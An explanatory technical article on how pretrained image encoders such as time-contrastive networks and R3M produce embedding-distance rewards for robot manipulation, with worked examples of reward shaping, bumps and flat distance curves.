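# Pretraining objectives and embedding-distance rewards for robot manipulation

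## How distance to a goal image becomes a robot's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. After each step, the robot receives a number called the reward, and it gradually changes its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase its total reward. In manipulation, where robots move objects with arms and grippers, someone has to decide what the reward should be for a half-open drawer or a badly folded towel. Writing reward rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to replace them with a picture of the finished task, the goal image. A neural network, the encoder, turns the robot's camera image and the goal image into lists of numbers called embeddings. The reward is higher when the two embeddings are closer together.

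This is an embedding-distance reward, and its quality depends on how the encoder was trained. Time-contrastive networks, R3M, VIP and LIV are well-known ways to train one. They differ in the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, so they produce different distances for the same pair of images.

### Why hand-written rewards are hard

The simplest reward is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise, but computing it requires a program that can detect success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that, with camera images, the programmer must work out where the objects are and then code a reliable success condition. The Lego-stacking robot in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) needed extra instruments to locate the bricks. A robot also learns almost nothing at first from a reward given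 only at the end, because an arm moving at random will hardly ever stack two bricks. Engineers therefore write dense rewards, which credit partial progress, with some reward for reaching the brick, more for grasping it, and still more for stacking it.

MetaWorld, a simulator with 50 tasks for a Sawyer robot arm, shows how much work it takes to write rewards by hand. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the history of its rewards in *Meta-World+*. The first version was a script for one task: move the gripper above the object and open it, descend, close the gripper, lift high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and descend again. The designers adapted it to the other tasks by deleting steps, and for some tasks the resulting policies did not succeed often, however much they were optimised. The second version used 50 mostly separate functions built from soft geometric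 constraints. With these, a standard learning algorithm reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Results under the two versions are not comparable. PaCo, a multi-task method, scored 26.2% on a ten-task set with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

FrankaKitchen, the other common simulator in this literature, puts a seven-jointed Franka arm in front of a stove, a microwave and some cabinets. Its hand-written reward is a weighted sum of four terms: the error in the object's position, the error in the robot's position, a bonus for approaching the object and a bonus for getting the object nearly into position. The simulator provides all those positions, but a camera in a real kitchen does not. *DenseReward* (2026) still described reward design as a central challenge in manipulation.

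### A picture, a frozen encoder and a distance

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, note that a goal image is easier to supply than a full demonstration and takes less expertise than a scripted reward. They also note that somebody usually has to do the task once to get the image, which works against the purpose of an autonomous robot. In experiments, the image is commonly the last frame of a demonstration. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), who introduced VIP in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, did this in FrankaKitchen. On a real robot, they averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations for a task.

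Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would be a poor way to measure progress toward the goal, because a slight shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel while closing a drawer changes few. Researchers hope that an encoder trained on enough video will ignore differences like the camera shift and keep those like the drawer's position.

The video usually shows people, because footage of robots is scarce. Ego4D is a large collection filmed by people wearing cameras during everyday tasks; VIP used a subset of about 72,000 short clips, or 4.3 million frames. EPIC-KITCHENS, the source for LIV, shows people working in their own kitchens, with 90,000 video segments and about 20,000 distinct text descriptions. Several of the training objectives build on InfoNCE, a loss that compares an item with one match and a set of mismatches, and falls as the match's score rises relative to the others.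 Training increases the share that a softmax over the scores gives the match. If the match scores 2 and three mismatches score 0, the usual softmax gives the match a 71% share.

After training, the engineers freeze the encoder, so its weights no longer change, and can then use it in two ways. In behaviour cloning, a policy learns without a reward by copying the actions in recorded demonstrations, and the encoder only supplies a compact description of the scene. When the encoder is used as a reward, its embedding must also carry information about progress on the task, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*. An encoder can therefore work well for behaviour cloning but give a poor reward.

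Write φ(o) for the embedding of the current image o and φ(g) for that of the goal image g. The usual score is the negative straight-line distance between them:

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The score is 0 when the embeddings are identical and becomes more negative as they move apart. The common alternative is cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between the two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a scaled version, S(o; g) = cos(φ(o), φ(g)) / (1 − γ), where γ is a number slightly below 1. Theory does not determine which measure is better. On a FrankaKitchen dataset, Cui and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked best for image goals and straight-line distance for language goals, in both cases after subtracting the embedding of the starting scene.

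### Two rewards from one distance

Suppose the robot moves from image o to image o′. Its reward can be the score of the new image, S(o′; g). This is the raw-distance reward, and it is never positive when S is a negative distance. The reward can instead be the change in score, S(o′; g) − S(o; g), which is positive when the step brings the robot closer to the goal and negative when it takes the robot farther away.

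The two can rank behaviour differently. Here is a four-step run that starts at distance 10 from the goal and ends at distance 1, with a small setback on the way.

| | Distance to goal | Raw-distance reward | Step-change reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | | |
| Step 1 | 7 | −7 | +3 |
| Step 2 | 8 | −8 | −1 |
| Step 3 | 4 | −4 | +4 |
| Step 4 | 1 | −1 | +3 |
| Total | | −20 | +9 |

The step changes add up to 9, which is 10 − 1, because each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once and so cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. A less direct run through distances 12, 12, 9 and 1 also gets −2 + 0 + 3 + 8 = 9. Under the raw-distance reward, it gets −34 instead of −20 because it spent longer far from the goal.

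The cancellation matters a great deal for trajectory optimisation, in which a program searches for the action sequence with the highest total reward. A common method, MPPI (model-predictive path integral control), samples a batch of action sequences, scores each, and shifts its plan toward those that scored well. In the VIP experiments, Ma and colleagues had MPPI propose 32 sequences of 12 actions at every step and ran each one in the simulator. The reward for each step was the reduction in distance to the goal image. A sequence's total therefore depended only on its last image, because all 32 sequences started at the same distance and the intermediate distances cancelled. A rise in distance that reverses within 12 steps doesn't harm such a planner, but a longer one can stop it. The kitchen tasks allow 50 or 100 steps, so the planner often chooses actions based on an image from well before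 the task could be finished.

Recent planners often use only the final distance to the goal, not a sum over time steps. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model that predicts future embeddings instead of running a simulator, chooses the actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal image's, measured by absolute differences. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) does the same with squared distance.

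When a policy learns from reward step by step, however, each intermediate reward affects what it learns. Researchers differ in the form of reward they use. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) uses the raw distance because it worked better in the paper's experiments.

### What reward shaping guarantees

Rewarding progress toward a goal can fail, as a well-known 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm showed. Klassen (2016) quotes it in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A learning agent riding a bicycle earned reward for riding toward the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

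Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general cure. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for a little less with each step of delay. They proved that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever Φ is, and that no other form of bonus can promise as much without further assumptions about the environment. The reason is again a telescoping sum. Over an episode of T steps, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, write it out, the discounted bonuses total γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is zero wherever an episode properly ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and no policy can influence its own starting point.

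The step-change reward is nearly of this form, and the LIV paper calls it potential-based. Strictly, it lacks the γ. Ma and colleagues make the relation exact in the VIP paper by splitting the change in two:

S(o′; g) − S(o; g) = (1 − γ)S(o′; g) + [γS(o′; g) − S(o; g)]

The bracket is a shaping bonus with S as the potential. The term before it is the raw-distance reward, scaled down by a factor of 50 if γ is 0.98. Since the bracket cannot change which policy is best, any difference in how policies rank must come from the small raw-distance term.

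The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy of the distance reward, but not that this policy performs the task the user had in mind. If an arm can get its image closer to the goal image by matching the arm's pose in that image than by pulling the handle, the distance reward favors the pose, and shaping does not change that.

There is also a smaller gap when an episode runs out of time, because the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish. At γ = 0.98 and 50 steps, its weight is still 0.36. With no discounting its weight is 1, which is why the two runs in the four-step example tie under one reward but not the other.

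A shaped reward can also leave the optimal policy unchanged without speeding up learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents in small grid worlds, varying only the reward. In a grid with a river of lava and a single crossing, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over a reward at the goal alone, and it more than doubled early deaths in the lava. They also tried rewarding progress without penalizing retreat, the same mistake as in the bicycle example, and none of 20 runs learned the task. Grid worlds are much simpler than robot manipulation, but the experiment isolates the effect of whether the distance accounts for obstacles between the agent and the goal.

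### Distance as a count of steps

Klassen points to a remark that the ideal potential Φ is the optimal value function, which gives the total reward the best policy would collect from each state. With this Φ, the learner has almost nothing left to learn.

For reaching a goal there is a standard version. Charge the robot 1 for every step until it arrives, so the reward is −1 per step and 0 at the goal. The goal-conditioned value function V(o; g) is the discounted total of those charges from image o when the robot pursues goal g. If the goal is k steps away along the best route, then

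−V(o; g) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.98, the setting in VIP, a state one step from the goal has a discounted distance of 1. Two steps give 1 + 0.98 = 1.98, and three give 1 + 0.98 + 0.9604 ≈ 2.94. These values are close to the number of steps, but each additional step adds less. Fifty steps give 31.8, and no state can be farther than 1/(1 − γ) = 50. This limit is why LIV's score divides a cosine by 1 − γ, which stretches it to the scale of discounted step counts.

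A distance that counts the steps needed to reach the goal accounts for obstacles, because opening a shut door between the gripper and the cup adds steps. VIP trains its embedding distance to approximate this number. Alakuijala and colleagues observe that, if actions have predictable effects and the goal is at distance zero from itself, any distance that ranks states in the same order as the true number of steps has the same optimal policy, even if its values differ.

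### Four demands on the distance

Reward geometry is the way distance to the goal varies across all the states a robot can reach. A good geometry meets four conditions: the distance falls along successful paths, falls in fairly even steps, has no false minima off those paths that could attract the robot, and is lowest only when the task is done. An encoder can meet any one of these conditions but fail the others.

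The distance to the goal should fall along a successful path, but straight-line distance in an embedding can easily rise. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The states lie on the curve (s, s²) with the goal at s = 2, and each action moves the robot forward along the curve by at most 1/8. The squared distance to the goal rises from 15.3 at s = −1.5 to 18 at s = −1 and 20 at s = 0, and later drops to zero. A planner that looks five actions ahead from s = −1 finds that every forward move increases the distance, so it never moves, even with exact predictions and a perfect search. Real tasks have the same problem. In PushT, where the robot pushes an object across a plane, all 89 successful runs of the paper's improved planner moved away from the goal at some point, as measured by physical error. Of 125 failures by a planner that aimed straight at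 the goal image, 100 ended with the robot stalled.

A distance curve plots each video frame's distance to the last frame, and a bump is a step at which the curve rises. A curve with no bumps may still be nearly useless if it stays flat for forty frames and drops in the last five. Over the flat stretch, a planner with a twelve-step horizon has no slope to follow, and a policy that learns from step changes gets rewards so small that noise in the embedding can swamp them. The distance should therefore fall by similar amounts at each step. A discounted distance cannot fall perfectly evenly, since at γ = 0.98 the step from fifty to forty-nine away reduces it by 0.37 and the last step reduces it by 1, but this change is much more gradual than a sudden drop after a flat stretch.

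A recording of a successful run can show whether the distance falls and how evenly, but it contains no frames of failures such as the gripper jammed beside the handle. A robot that is still learning, or a planner sampling actions, will reach many such states. If one of them has a lower distance than all the states around it, the robot gets stuck there. Hand-picked physical distances have this defect too. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports adding a penalty for distance from the goal state to two simulated manipulation tasks, one with a ring and one with a key. The penalty had little effect on the ring task but considerably hurt performance on the key task, because from far away it pulled the policy toward a poor local optimum.

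The remaining requirement is that unfinished states score clearly below the goal. The goal image is always at distance zero from itself, and Alakuijala and colleagues cap their reward so that no state can score above the goal, but an unfinished state can still score almost as well. The risk is greatest when the object that matters is small, as it usually is. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, tested this on 21 placement tasks. For each task, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in a simulator and checked whether embedding distance ranked the outcomes by how near the object had come to its target. For six frozen encoders from the general-purpose DINO and V-JEPA families, the rank correlation was at most 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking outcomes by the distance between the centres of the object's outline in the outcome and goal images gave 0.87.

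For one of the DINO encoders, 64% of the distance came from patches of background, 33% from the robot and under 3% from the object. The 0.11 was measured on images with the arm removed, so removing it did not help. These encoders compare images patch by patch, whereas R3M and VIP each produce a single vector for the whole image, so the figures do not transfer directly. Still, a reward that adds up differences over a whole image will depend little on a cup that fills only a few patches, unless the encoder has been trained to give the cup more weight.

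## Time-contrastive networks: near in time, near in the embedding

*Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) uses the time of each video frame as a label to train encoders for robots that learn by watching people, without anyone labelling what the footage shows. The paper presents one training loss for footage from two cameras and another for footage from one. Unlike the goal-image rewards of the previous section, its reward compares the robot with a whole demonstration.

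Both losses are versions of the triplet loss that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used to recognise faces. A triplet consists of an anchor image a, a positive p that should lie near it and a negative n that should lie farther away. Its loss is

L = max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + 0.2)

The 0.2 is the margin. If the positive is at squared distance 0.3 from the anchor and the negative at 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away. Once the negative's squared distance is 0.5 or more, the loss is zero and the triplet stops affecting the weights. FaceNet scales every embedding to length 1, so squared distances run from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones, and the margin is a twentieth of that range. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a loss of 0.2 on every triplet,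 so that trivial solution does not minimise the loss.

In FaceNet, the anchor and positive show the same person and the negative shows someone else. Sermanet and colleagues kept the loss formula and margin but chose the three images by time.

### Two cameras at the same instant

For the multi-view loss, two people film the same action with smartphones. One performs the task while filming it from a steady viewpoint, and the other moves around freely. The anchor is a frame from one phone, and the positive is the frame the other phone recorded at the same instant. The negative is a frame from another moment in the same video as the anchor, often a nearby frame that looks very similar to it.

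The anchor and positive show the same state of the world but differ in angle, scale, blur and background, so the encoder has to ignore the viewpoint to embed them close together. The negative always comes from the same video as the positive and may show the same room, cup and hands, so the encoder has to separate it from the anchor by what has changed, such as the tilt of a bottle.

This loss pushes the embeddings of neighbouring moments apart, and it does not require the frame at two seconds to lie closer to the frame at three seconds than to the frame at five. Neighbouring frames may still end up close together, because networks tend to give similar images similar embeddings.

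### One camera and a window of time

The single-view loss does train frames that are near in time to be near in the embedding. The positive is a random frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is a random frame from the same video more than 0.4 seconds away, twice the positive range. Frames between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds from the anchor are not used as positives or negatives.

Two frames from one camera a fifth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so the positive pair teaches the encoder little beyond pixel similarity. In particular, it doesn't teach the encoder to ignore viewpoint. The negatives teach the encoder to register change, but that change need not come from the task itself. If the person filming drifts to the left during the task, the encoder can use the drift to tell early frames from late ones.

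The encoder also learns only coarse information about time. The loss requires the same margin for a frame half a second from the anchor as for one four seconds away, and it never compares the two. It also doesn't distinguish forward from backward, since the windows extend both ways and a reversed video gives the same triplets. *RARM* (2026), a reward model that compares five-frame clips, adds direction by including time-reversed clips among its negatives.

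The single-view version is still used. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) includes it as a baseline with the same 0.2-second setting, and R3M trains with a variant that replaces the triplet loss with InfoNCE.

### A reward that follows a demonstration

To train a robot, Sermanet and colleagues embedded every frame of one human demonstration, giving a sequence v₁, v₂, …, v_T. They embedded the robot's camera images in the same way, giving w₁, w₂, …, w_T. The reward at step t compares the two sequences at that step:

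R_t = −α‖w_t − v_t‖² − β√(ε + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

Here α and β are weights and ε is a small constant. The first term is the squared distance, and the second is a Huber-style term that behaves like ordinary distance except very close to zero. The squared term dominates while the robot is far from the demonstration, and the Huber-style term keeps the reward sensitive to small changes in distance once the robot is close. With both weights at 1 and ε negligible, moving from distance 2 to 1.9 gains 0.39 from the squared term and 0.1 from the Huber-style term. Moving from 0.2 to 0.1 gains only 0.03 from the first but still 0.1 from the second.

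The reward compares the robot with a new demonstration frame at every step, rather than with a single goal image. At step 20, the robot earns reward for resembling frame 20. If the demonstrator has to back away from the cup before reaching it, the robot earns reward for doing the same, even if this takes it further from the final image in the embedding. That increase in distance can stop a planner that aims straight at the goal. The encoder only has to recognise when the robot and the person are at the same stage, despite their different arms and camera angles, and the multi-view loss trains it to do almost exactly that.

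Matching a demonstration frame by frame requires a full demonstration, and the robot has to keep to its timing. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, call this a limitation for tasks that robots must perform at different speeds, or whose parts can be done in more than one order. In their simulated sweeping task, agents of different shapes push three blocks into a zone. A long stick can sweep all three at once, while a gripper often moves them one at a time, and its demonstrations were more than twice as long on average. Matching the two frame by frame would compare unrelated stages of the task. A goal-image reward doesn't impose this timing, but it needs a distance that is meaningful from the start of the task to the end.

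### Pouring, on video and on a robot

Sermanet and colleagues first tested their encoders on videos of people pouring liquids, each about five seconds long. They used 133 sequences (about 11 minutes) for training, 17 for validation and 30 for testing. The test videos showed only clear cups, so the researchers could check whether the encoder detected how full the cups were. The network used the lower layers of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and produced embeddings of 32 numbers.

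For each frame of one test video, the encoder picked the frame with the nearest embedding in another video. A person had marked four events in every video: the hand's first contact with the container, the first and last frames with liquid flowing, and the hand's last contact. These marks show roughly where the matching frame should be. The alignment error is the distance between that position and the chosen frame, as a percentage of the segment's length. The classification error is how often the chosen frame differed in attributes such as the container's angle.

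| Encoder | Alignment error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Single-view, triplet loss | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Multi-view, triplet loss | 18.8% | 21.4% |

ImageNet features aligned the videos no better than chance. Single-view training improved on chance by only 2.3 percentage points, against 9.3 for multi-view training. Shuffle and learn, which trains a network to check whether frames are in the right order, also aligned videos better than the single-view encoder. Those two were in the opposite order in an earlier version of the paper, which used 180 training videos and larger embeddings. There, the single-view error was 20.2% and shuffle and learn's was 21.6%. The multi-view encoder did best in both versions.

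The second camera cut the error on hand contact from 12.6% to 7.8%, and on the container's angle from 41.2% to 34.8%. It barely changed the error on whether the receiving cup contained liquid, which was 31.9% with one view and 31.5% with two, against 48.4% for random choice. Sermanet and colleagues had argued that the encoder would need to model the amount of liquid or the pose of the hands to tell neighbouring frames apart. It seems to have learned the hands better than the liquid. This would be a serious weakness in a goal-image reward, because the liquid in the cup distinguishes a finished pour from an arm that is only in the right pose.

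In the robot experiment, a real seven-jointed KUKA arm had to pour beads by following a single video of a person pouring liquid. The encoder was trained on about an hour of multi-view footage. Roughly a third showed people pouring, a third showed people doing things other than pouring, such as moving cups or tipping them over, and a third showed robot arms handling cups. The robot footage was important for matching the robot's movements to the person's. Unlike an encoder trained only on successful human videos, this one was trained on footage that included the robot's own arm and many unsuccessful states.

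The robot made ten attempts per iteration, and the experimenters weighed the beads in the receiving cup after each attempt. With the multi-view encoder, the robot was pouring consistently after about 10 iterations, or 100 attempts. Learning from a second demonstration took 20 iterations. The robot failed to learn the task with shuffle and learn, ImageNet features or the single-view encoder, even though the single-view encoder had trained on the same recordings. The curves average only four runs per encoder. For every method, the experimenters set the initial exploration higher on the wrist joint, which matters most for pouring.

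The single-view encoder's failure is weaker evidence against goal images than it may seem. The robot had to match images from its own camera to a video of a person filmed from another viewpoint, and single-view training doesn't teach an encoder to match across viewpoints. This difficulty disappears when the goal image comes from the robot's own camera.

In a second experiment, a simulated KUKA arm had to move plates from one dish rack to another. A person demonstrated the task in virtual reality, using a free-floating gripper. Over 10 iterations of 10 attempts each, the arm learned to reach for the plate, then to grasp and lift it, and then to carry it to the other rack. This suggests that the tracking reward can guide a task with several stages, though the paper reports no comparison with the other encoders on this task.

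Sermanet and colleagues trained a separate network for each task and acknowledged that multi-view video is much scarcer than ordinary video. Large collections such as Ego4D consist mostly of single-camera footage, so later encoders pre-trained on them could adopt only the single-view version of the idea, which had failed on the robot.

### A loss of zero and two bumps

Suppose an engineer uses a single-view encoder and takes the last frame of a successful video as the goal image. The following distances satisfy the loss perfectly.

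| Time before the end | 2.4 s | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the last frame | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the last frame as anchor, only the frame at 0.1 seconds falls inside the positive window, and the other four are negatives. Each negative must have a squared distance of at least 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to satisfy the margin. The smallest is 0.4, so all four triplets have zero loss. Yet the distance curve rises twice, from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.4 to 0.7.

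Using the frame at 0.1 seconds as another anchor, with the last frame as its positive, does not rule out the bumps. A 32-number embedding has enough dimensions for the earlier frames to differ from the last one in mutually perpendicular directions. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine between a frame and the last frame is 1 minus half their squared distance. The frames at 0.1 and 1.2 seconds then have cosines of 0.95 and 0.8 with the last frame, and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48. This is the smallest squared distance from the anchor to any negative, and it is still above 0.3. Every possible triplet from these six frames has zero loss.

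A robot following this curve would be penalised for making progress. The straight-line distances, which are the square roots of the values on the curve, are 0.71, 0.95, 0.63, 0.84 and 0.32 before the final zero. A step-change reward would give the robot −0.24 for the first step and −0.20 for the third. For a planner that starts 1.2 seconds from the end and looks 0.6 seconds ahead, the distance would rise from 0.63 to 0.84, so the planner would choose to stay in place.

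A flat curve can satisfy the loss too. If every frame more than 0.4 seconds from the end had a squared distance of 0.9 from the last frame, the loss with the last frame as anchor would again be zero. In a five-second pour, the distance could stay constant for the first 4.6 seconds and fall only in the last 0.4.

The loss permits these distances, but a trained network may well do better. In *Moving Out* (2025), a study of physical collaboration between people and AI agents, the time-contrastive distance from the first frame rose smoothly along five training and five test trajectories. Abrunhosa Rodrigues and Putze argue more generally in *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry* (2026) that an encoder that satisfies local consistency everywhere must have a coherent global structure. Their encoder, trained on human motion recordings, traced smoother paths than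 a chance baseline.

Neither result guarantees that distance to the goal falls along a path. A smooth path can bend away from its endpoint, as the curve (s, s²) did in the previous section. Distance from the start is also an unreliable measure of progress, because it can increase while the goal gets farther away. For example, a walker who heads west around a lake before turning north toward a town initially moves away from both the starting point and the town.

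Tests of temporal order have a similar gap. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) measured order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the matches between two videos come in perfect order and −1 when they come in reverse. On pouring videos, a time-contrastive encoder scored 0.867 in one training set-up, compared with 0.852 for the paper's own method, and 0.665 in another, compared with 0.750. A high score means that the encoder can match corresponding moments, but tau doesn't measure how far each moment lies from the one before it.

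Zakka and colleagues came closer to a direct test in their block-sweeping experiments. They retrained a single-view time-contrastive encoder, with positives one frame away and a negative window of four frames, and rewarded agents for approaching the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames. The policy received the positions of the agent and blocks directly, so the encoder affected learning only through the reward. Agents learned more slowly with this encoder than with one trained by cycle-consistency, which matches each frame to another video and back, even when the demonstrations came from an agent of the same shape. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried time contrast with goal images.

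Ma and colleagues describe the temporal consistency of standard time contrast as coarse and report many local minima, although their plotted comparison with VIP used R3M's version of the loss. The counterexample shows why changing the window would not fix this. A different window moves the boundary between positives and negatives, but the loss still does not compare negatives with each other, and only such comparisons could order the distant frames.

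The loss also doesn't constrain the distance between a failure and the goal. The pouring footage included spills, but Sermanet and colleagues always took negatives from the same sequence as the anchor. Training could therefore separate one moment of a spill from another but never compared a spill with the last frame of a successful pour in a different video.

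## R3M: time contrast with a language score

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of single-view time contrast to Ego4D. The goal was one encoder that engineers could download, freeze and use for any manipulation task, much as they already reuse image classifiers trained on ImageNet. R3M changes which frames the time loss compares and adds a second loss that uses written descriptions of the videos, along with a small penalty on large embeddings.

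### Five frames and a sentence

The Ego4D recordings come from more than 70 locations and total over 3,500 hours. A recording can last several hours, but it is split into short clips, each with a sentence describing what the camera wearer is doing. At every training step, the program draws 16 clips and takes five frames from each. One frame comes from the first fifth of the clip and one from the last fifth. The other three, called i, j and k, are in temporal order. The time loss compares i, j and k, while the language loss also uses the two outer frames.

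During training, the program crops each clip at random but uses the same crop for all its frames, so the encoder cannot use the crop to tell the frames apart. Nair and colleagues trained the released models for 1.5 million steps. The encoder is a ResNet, a standard image network, and the largest released model, ResNet-50, produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers.

The total loss is

L = L_time + L_language + 0.00001 ‖φ(i)‖₁ + 0.00001 ‖φ(i)‖₂

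The L1 norm, ‖φ(i)‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the embedding's entries, and the L2 norm is the embedding's ordinary length. Penalising the L1 norm tends to push small entries to zero. Nair and colleagues expected an embedding with fewer active entries to reduce a problem in behaviour cloning, where a policy makes small errors and drifts into states that the demonstrations don't contain, leaving it with nothing to copy. The penalties have tiny weights, so an embedding whose absolute values sum to 1,000 adds only 0.01 to the loss through its L1 norm. The penalties also treat all entries alike, so they don't specifically favour the cup over the wall behind it.

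### Distances from an earlier frame

Write d(i, j) for the straight-line distance between the embeddings of frames i and j. For one clip, the time loss is

L_time = −log [ e^(−d(i,j)) / ( e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k)) + e^(−d(i,x)) ) ]

where x is a frame from another clip. This is InfoNCE with frame i as the anchor, j as its match, and k and x as the mismatches. The loss falls as j moves closer to i relative to the other two.

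Unlike the single-view triplet loss, R3M's loss compares even distant frames with each other, because frame j counts as the match whenever frame k comes after it. Over many samples, training orders near, intermediate and distant frames by their distance from an early frame. The loss also has a direction, since the anchor always comes before the frames it is compared with.

The mismatched clips are also new, but they probably help a reward less than they might seem to, because another clip usually shows a different room, which the encoder can recognise from the background. The hard comparison for a robot is between a gripper holding the handle and one jammed beside it in the same kitchen, and the loss doesn't specifically target such pairs.

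When the other clip is far away in the embedding, its term nearly vanishes and the loss simplifies to

L_time ≈ log(1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = d(i, k) − d(i, j)

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Unlike the triplet loss, which stops falling once the gap reaches the margin, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but only slightly beyond a gap of about 5.

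The trouble for a goal-image reward is the choice of anchor. The loss orders the distances from an earlier frame to later ones, whereas the reward depends on the distances from successive frames to a later goal. Take a video of three frames with

d(0, 1) = 1, d(0, 2) = 2, d(1, 2) = 2.5

These distances are possible in a plane, with frame 0 at the origin, frame 1 one unit to the left, and frame 2 two units away, mostly upwards and slightly to the right. This layout has the ordering that the loss encourages, because frame 1 is closer to frame 0 than frame 2 is. But if frame 2 is the goal image, the distance to the goal goes from 2 to 2.5 to 0. A robot that reproduced the first step of this successful video would get a step-change reward of −0.5.

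More training may not remove the bump. If the encoder makes all three distances five times larger, the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.007, but the bump grows from 0.5 to 2.5.

Playing the clips backwards would fix the direction. The latest frame would become the anchor, and the same formula would require frame j to be closer to it than frame i is. Adding a mirrored term to the loss can have the same effect. The appendix to the R3M paper describes several departures from the printed equations, such as using three mismatched clips instead of one. The code behind the released models may also include a mirrored term. Such a term would rule out the three-frame example, because it requires d(1, 2) to be smaller than d(0, 2). An encoder that met this requirement on every triple of frames would produce no bumps on its training videos.

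Even with either end as the anchor, the loss could still allow very uneven steps. Suppose the encoder places five successive frames on a number line at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100. Every triple is in the right order from both ends, and every gap is at least 5, so the loss for each triple is at most 0.007 with either anchor. The distances to the last frame are 100, 95, 90, 85 and 0, so the step-change reward is 5 for each of the first three steps and 85 for the final one. Both versions of the loss rank distances without tying them to the number of steps remaining.

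### A score outside the distance

An encoder can satisfy a time loss just by tracking camera drift, so R3M adds the language loss to encourage it to capture what matters in the task. Nair and colleagues reason that an embedding used to predict a phrase like "putting the apple on the plate" should capture the state of the apple and the plate.

The prediction comes from a head, a separate five-layer network (a multilayer perceptron) attached to the encoder. It takes the embeddings of the clip's first frame and the current frame, along with an encoding of the sentence from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. It outputs a single score for how well the change between the two frames completes the activity the sentence describes.

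The loss on this score is again InfoNCE. A later frame must score higher than an earlier frame from the same clip, and higher than frames from clips that the sentence does not describe. Within each clip, the program compares the last frame with the first, frame j with frame i, and frame k with frame j, which trains the score to rise through the video. The mismatched clips make the score depend on the sentence, since without them a head that only estimated elapsed time would achieve a low loss.

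The language score depends on the direction of time, unlike the time loss as printed. But an embedding-distance reward uses only the distance between two embeddings, without the head that computes the score, so progress that changes the score may not change the reward. For example, an embedding might have only two entries, one for how far a drawer is open and one for the position of the arm. The arm moves from 2 to 4 as it pulls, then returns to rest at 0. The head multiplies the drawer entry by 10 and gives the arm entry no weight.

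| Frame | Drawer entry | Arm entry | Head's score | Distance to last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The score rises by at least 3 at every step, so when the softmax compares any two frames of the video, it gives the later one at least 95%. The distances also follow the order that the printed time loss rewards. From frame 0, the distances to the later frames are 1.04, 2.09 and 2.24, and from frame 1 they are 1.04 and 3.08. But the distance to the last frame rises at every step except the final one.

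The language loss is useful in this example because it puts the drawer's position into the embedding. A policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn to give that entry a large weight, as the head did. The plain distance instead weights each entry by how much its value varies, and here the arm varies four times as much as the drawer.

The head can also compare the current image with the first frame. If the drawer is already open at the start, a later image of an open drawer is no evidence that the robot opened it. The head can in principle take this into account, unlike the distance between the current image and the goal image, which doesn't involve the first frame. However, *DecisionNCE* (2024) points out that R3M overlooks transitions between intermediate frames because it always measures change from the start of the video.

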